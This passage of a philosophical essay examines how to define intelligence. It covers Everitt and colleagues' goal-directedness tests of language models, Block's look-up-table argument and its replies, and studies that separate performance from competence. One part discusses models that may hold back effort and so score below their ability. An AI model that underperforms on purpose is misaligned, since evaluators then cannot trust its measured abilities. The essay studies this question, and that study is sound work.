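For the first task, they measured each model's error when it only had to estimate a block's height. They then simulated a model that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks with the tallest estimates. With five blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulated towers average 17 cm, but the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm. The model gained 1.2 cm over random stacking, out of the 2 cm its measuring skill allowed, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. A model that measures less accurately could build a lower tower and still score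 1, if the tower was as tall as its measuring skill allowed.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs in each setting. No model seemed fully goal-directed on information gathering or the combined task, although the results left some doubt about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built poor towers. GPT-4o built a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan, so it scored lower for goal-directedness.

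Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when instructed to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its measuring skill should have allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. The ranking also partly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower of 15 blocks that kept falling down. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would want hundreds of tasks in many domains to establish the trait firmly.

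The gap could have other explanations. A model might have the separate skills but not know how to combine them. In the logs, however, the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Longer conversations didn't explain the gap either. But companies may train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead, just as the child may prefer to play outside. These models are also far behind those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

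The method separates ability from motivation by comparing the model's results in two settings, without looking inside the model. It works only if the model tries harder in one setting than in the other. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, so they will underestimate a model's ability if it holds back on both. Likewise, if the child solves the puzzle once her teacher offers a prize, she was able to solve it all along, but if she doesn't, she may be unable to, or she may not want the prize.

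Evidence from inside a system could help in such cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model navigating a grid to reach a goal. The researchers could decode a rough map of the model's location and the goal's from its internal activity, and its moves broadly fitted that map. When such an agent goes the wrong way, a researcher can check whether its map had the goal in the wrong place or the agent went elsewhere even though the map was right.

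## Whether the same results by different means count as the same intelligence

Learning how a system works can change our opinion of its successes as well as its failures. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse as sensibly as a person but, in his view, would have no intelligence. If he is right, two systems can get the same results even though only one is intelligent, so no definition based purely on results can be correct.

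### Block's machine

Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which. One problem is that judges can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a better definition, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The word "capacity" also takes care of motivation, since someone who pretends to be stupid can still have the capacity to reply sensibly. His argument against this definition has three premises:

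1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up stored replies could have that capacity, for conversations of any fixed length.
3. Such a machine has no intelligence.

Block concluded that intelligence is not the same as the capacity to behave in certain ways, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He called this view psychologism.

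The second premise relies on there being only a finite number of different conversations that people can type in an hour. In principle, a large team could list them all and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them, all without working out what any sentence means.

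For the third premise, Block said that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant until we learn his method. But he thought a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence rather than merely display its makers', just as children have their own even if their parents taught them well.

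He also did not think that an intelligent being has to work as humans do. If we met Martians who behaved like us but whose minds worked differently, calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. His argument therefore rules out one kind of process without specifying the right one. He said only that the machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness", and that he wished he could say more about what this is.

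### How large the table would be

The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also described a more economical machine, which stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. By his figures, it would need about this many replies for the judge's latest remark alone:

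| Remarks by the judge | Replies to store | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | About 100 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms |
| 50 (an hour) | 10⁷⁵⁰ | |

Changing Block's guess would move these limits by only a few remarks. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated a stricter limit from how much information space can hold and how long signals take to cross it. According to his summary in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), a machine relying on memory alone could pass a test of a few seconds at most.

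If something converses sensibly for an hour about whatever we like, we can be sure that it is not looking up whole conversations. This is a good answer to the worry that a real machine might pass the Turing test that way. But Block was criticising a claim about what intelligence is, and his criticism only requires such a machine to be logically possible. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott (2013) quotes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, defend Turing by saying that he never offered a definition, only a test that works in the actual world. That defence is consistent with Block's conclusion, because it treats conversation as evidence of intelligence and leaves open what intelligence is.

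### Do the replies concede the point?

Legg and Hutter reject the third premise, since they accept that a look-up table could be highly intelligent. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they add that Block's objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour, which includes most intelligence tests. Their position is consistent and conflicts with Block's less than it seems to. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, and set aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter measure a quantity, which they can do without claiming that a high-scoring system thinks.

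Others agree with Block that the table is unintelligent but try to explain why by its results. One explanation is that a finite table fails outside the cases it covers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 times 12 and so can't give 13 times 12. Similarly, Block's machine can't reply once its hour is up. Block answered that people run out too, since few could take a conversation test lasting 90 years, and a big enough table could cover a human lifetime. One could object that a person with unlimited memory who never got tired or died could go on indefinitely. But this objection already relies on facts about how she produces her replies, because it describes what her mental mechanisms would do under other conditions.

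Universal intelligence doesn't exclude the table either, although it covers infinitely many environments. As Leike and Hutter pointed out, a program that stores AIXI's choices for enough opening rounds can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami also rejects Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its internal processing. Defending an effect-based definition in this way requires finding a difference in behaviour that a larger table could not remove.

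A second reply is that the table is absurdly inefficient. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns the complaint into a measure, which for a table of m replies of b bits each is

log₂(m) ÷ (m × b).

If each reply takes 100 bits, a table of 1,000 replies scores about 0.0001 and a table of a million scores about 0.0000002. A table that covers every 100-word conversation from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and scores almost zero.

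Limiting storage gives the verdict most people want, but Block was right to call such replies a concession, because two systems with identical conversations can get different scores depending on how much they store. The concession is small, since a limit on storage puts few constraints on how an intelligent system should work. Block thought the limit also left room for other counterexamples. He imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. Its task doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, yet he doubted that it would be thinking.

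The third reply credits the machine's builders, as Block himself did. One could keep an effect-based definition by treating the builders and the table as one system, as Yudkowsky does with the engineers and economy behind a power plant. But deciding that the builders belong in the system requires knowing where the machine's answers came from. The third reply also fails if the machine had no builders. In a footnote, Block imagined the same machine arising by cosmic accident, and he thought it would be just as unintelligent because its processing would still be elementary.

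McDermott questions whether the table is unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could convert it into a table that gives the same replies, much as programmers speed up software by calculating some values in advance. McDermott argues that we should then grant the table whatever mental states we granted the program. This makes the third premise harder to take for granted. But to build the table, the procedure would have to work out the model's reply to every possible remark, so it seems more natural to say that the thinking happened then and that the table records it. McDermott's argument also supports Block in one respect, because it bases the table's intelligence on its relation to a particular program and not on its replies alone.

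### People and a simple program on the same exercises

Identical behaviour is hard to arrange outside thought experiments, but people and a very simple program once got nearly the same score on a test derived from universal intelligence. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave seven exercises each to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers at a university, aged 20 to 50. They gave the same exercises to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation and adjusts the values as rewards arrive.

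Each exercise took place in a small world of 3 to 9 connected cells, which people saw as coloured squares. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The players saw the characters only as neutral symbols and had to find out which was which. They had 20 moves in the smallest world, 80 in the largest, and 350 across all the exercises. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random would average zero.

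Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. Both did worse when the characters' pattern was more complex, with correlations of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people.

The exercises may have been too narrow. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and the worlds were tiny. The researchers had chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, or about four billion steps of practice in similar worlds. The people had no such practice, though they had a lifetime of other experience. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent and concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

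Alternatively, the definition itself may miss something. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that larger worlds and longer sessions might not favour people, because people found the hardest patterns very difficult and Q-learning improves with more practice. They placed more of the blame on how universal intelligence weights environments, which favours simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction. If so, the exercises were narrow partly because of the definition they came from. But results from 20 people in seven simplified worlds can't establish what would happen over the full range of environments.

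Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted to give more weight to environments that reward social skills and accumulated knowledge. People would probably do better on such a test. But if the designer chooses those environments because they let intelligence "show its full potential", the designer needs an idea of intelligence before choosing the weights, so the weights can't be what defines it.

A small change to the exercise might also reveal a difference in method behind the equal scores. If Good and Evil swapped symbols halfway through, a person might realise what had happened after one or two bad rewards. Q-learning would go on using its old values, and with the researchers' settings each new reward would move a value only 5 per cent of the way towards the new estimate.

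### What success shows about current AI

The same question divides people who disagree about whether today's AI systems are intelligent. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, writes that "Intelligence is not behavior". A program can beat the best chess players by searching a tree of possible moves, a method people devised for such games, or it might do so by general intelligence, and we can't tell which from the victory alone. He says that inferring general intelligence from a correct answer is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since something other than general intelligence could have produced the answer.

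He applies this to the ARC puzzles. In principle, a company could generate every likely puzzle, pay people to label the rules, and train a model to report the labels. The people would then have done the reasoning. More generally, he attributes the success of AI models to humans, who supply the data, the design of the network and the definition of the problem.

Roitblat is right that one success can't prove which method produced it, but it can still be good evidence. Success on puzzles that nobody could have labelled in advance is more probable if the system can reason than if it only reports labels. Roitblat also predicted that the models of the time couldn't solve "insight problems", which need a new way of looking at them, when no answer was known. Later models have done so. In 2026 an AI system solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem by combining two areas of mathematics in a way that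 people had hardly tried.

Eddy Keming Chen (not the Chen who defines intelligence by prediction), Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take the opposite view in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, arguing from AI systems' performance that they already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third. They don't think general intelligence requires perfection, a body or a human way of thinking.

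Their main argument is that fairness requires us to judge machines as we judge other people. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads", but infer intelligence from what they say and do. They also reject learning efficiency as a requirement, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet would agree that the two play equally well, but he would not conclude that they are equally intelligent.

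In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the look-up table as an objection. He argued that when a person answers well, we judge what her answers show using our knowledge that she has a human brain and isn't cheating with a phone. Similarly, shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more closely if they know that someone has been making imitation fruit.

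This is a strong reply to the argument from fairness, because the same evidence can support different conclusions when we know different things about the systems. But it doesn't show that language models are unintelligent. Maudlin assumes they are when he says they prove that an unintelligent system with good output needn't be larger than the universe. *Representation in large language models* considers whether language models are look-up tables and finds that the tests strongly suggest they don't always rely on one.

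In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) goes further than Maudlin. He argues that we already have a sufficient explanation of what language models do, because we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. To establish intelligence, he would require behaviour that this mechanism alone can't fully explain. But no physical system could pass such a test if we fully understood its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the firing of neurons, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing whether it does so by memory, reasoning or both.

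### Finding out the means from performance

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes a more practical approach. In the Quanta Magazine podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she distinguishes performance, or what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. A student can perform well without competence by memorising a textbook solution, or freeze in an exam and perform badly despite being competent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that failing one test doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, since the wording or the required format may have caused the failure.

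Mitchell recommends the controls that psychologists use with babies and animals. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been reading people's faces. More recently, an AI system kept answering questions about scientific diagrams after researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away.

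Pfungst worked out how the horse succeeded without looking inside it, by changing the conditions and watching when it failed. So Roitblat is too pessimistic if he means that performance can never reveal a method, and Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks need to know not only that a system succeeds at many tasks but also what happens when someone removes the possible shortcuts.

To check for shortcuts, Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, asked three models to solve 480 simple puzzles like those in ARC and to state the rule behind each answer (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). OpenAI's o3, given the grids as numbers and allowed to run its own code, got 76 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw pictures. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended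 idea, compared with about 7 per cent of people's.

In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent values, sorting them, and returning the second smallest. If the strip contains colours numbered 2, 5 and 8, in that order, both rules give 5. If the order is 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2 but Claude's still gives 5.

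The study could also have underestimated the models' ability. Given pictures instead of numbers, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent. The comparison with people is rough, because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct answers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would use the same shortcuts. The models tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026. The puzzle with the strip still shows how two methods can agree on every example in a test but give different answers to the next one.

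### When the means matter

Roitblat describes another such case, in which the problem is to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might reach the same answer by noticing that each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners are the same colour, so the board no longer has equal numbers of black and white squares. On a larger board, the computer has to search again, while the person can answer at once.

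For someone who will only use the ordinary board, the difference doesn't matter, apart from the computation the search requires. Roitblat accepts this for practical tools, and says a benchmark is appropriate when its task is the actual goal, such as reading X-rays correctly. But if a hospital tests a program on scans from one machine and then buys a different machine, the test doesn't cover the new scans. The hospital needs to know whether the program recognises tumours or some feature of the old machine's images. It could test the program again on the new scans, and would then need to know less about how it works. Knowing how a program works is most useful when such a test would be too slow or dangerous, or when nobody knows what the new cases will be like.

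The man who copied his moves between two grandmasters is easy to expose by having him face a single opponent, because he would have nobody to copy. Block's machine is designed so that no question asked within its hour would expose it. The computer that simulates your particles would be even harder to expose, because it would answer as you would for years. Block may be right that it wouldn't be thinking, but someone who only wanted its answers would have no reason to care.
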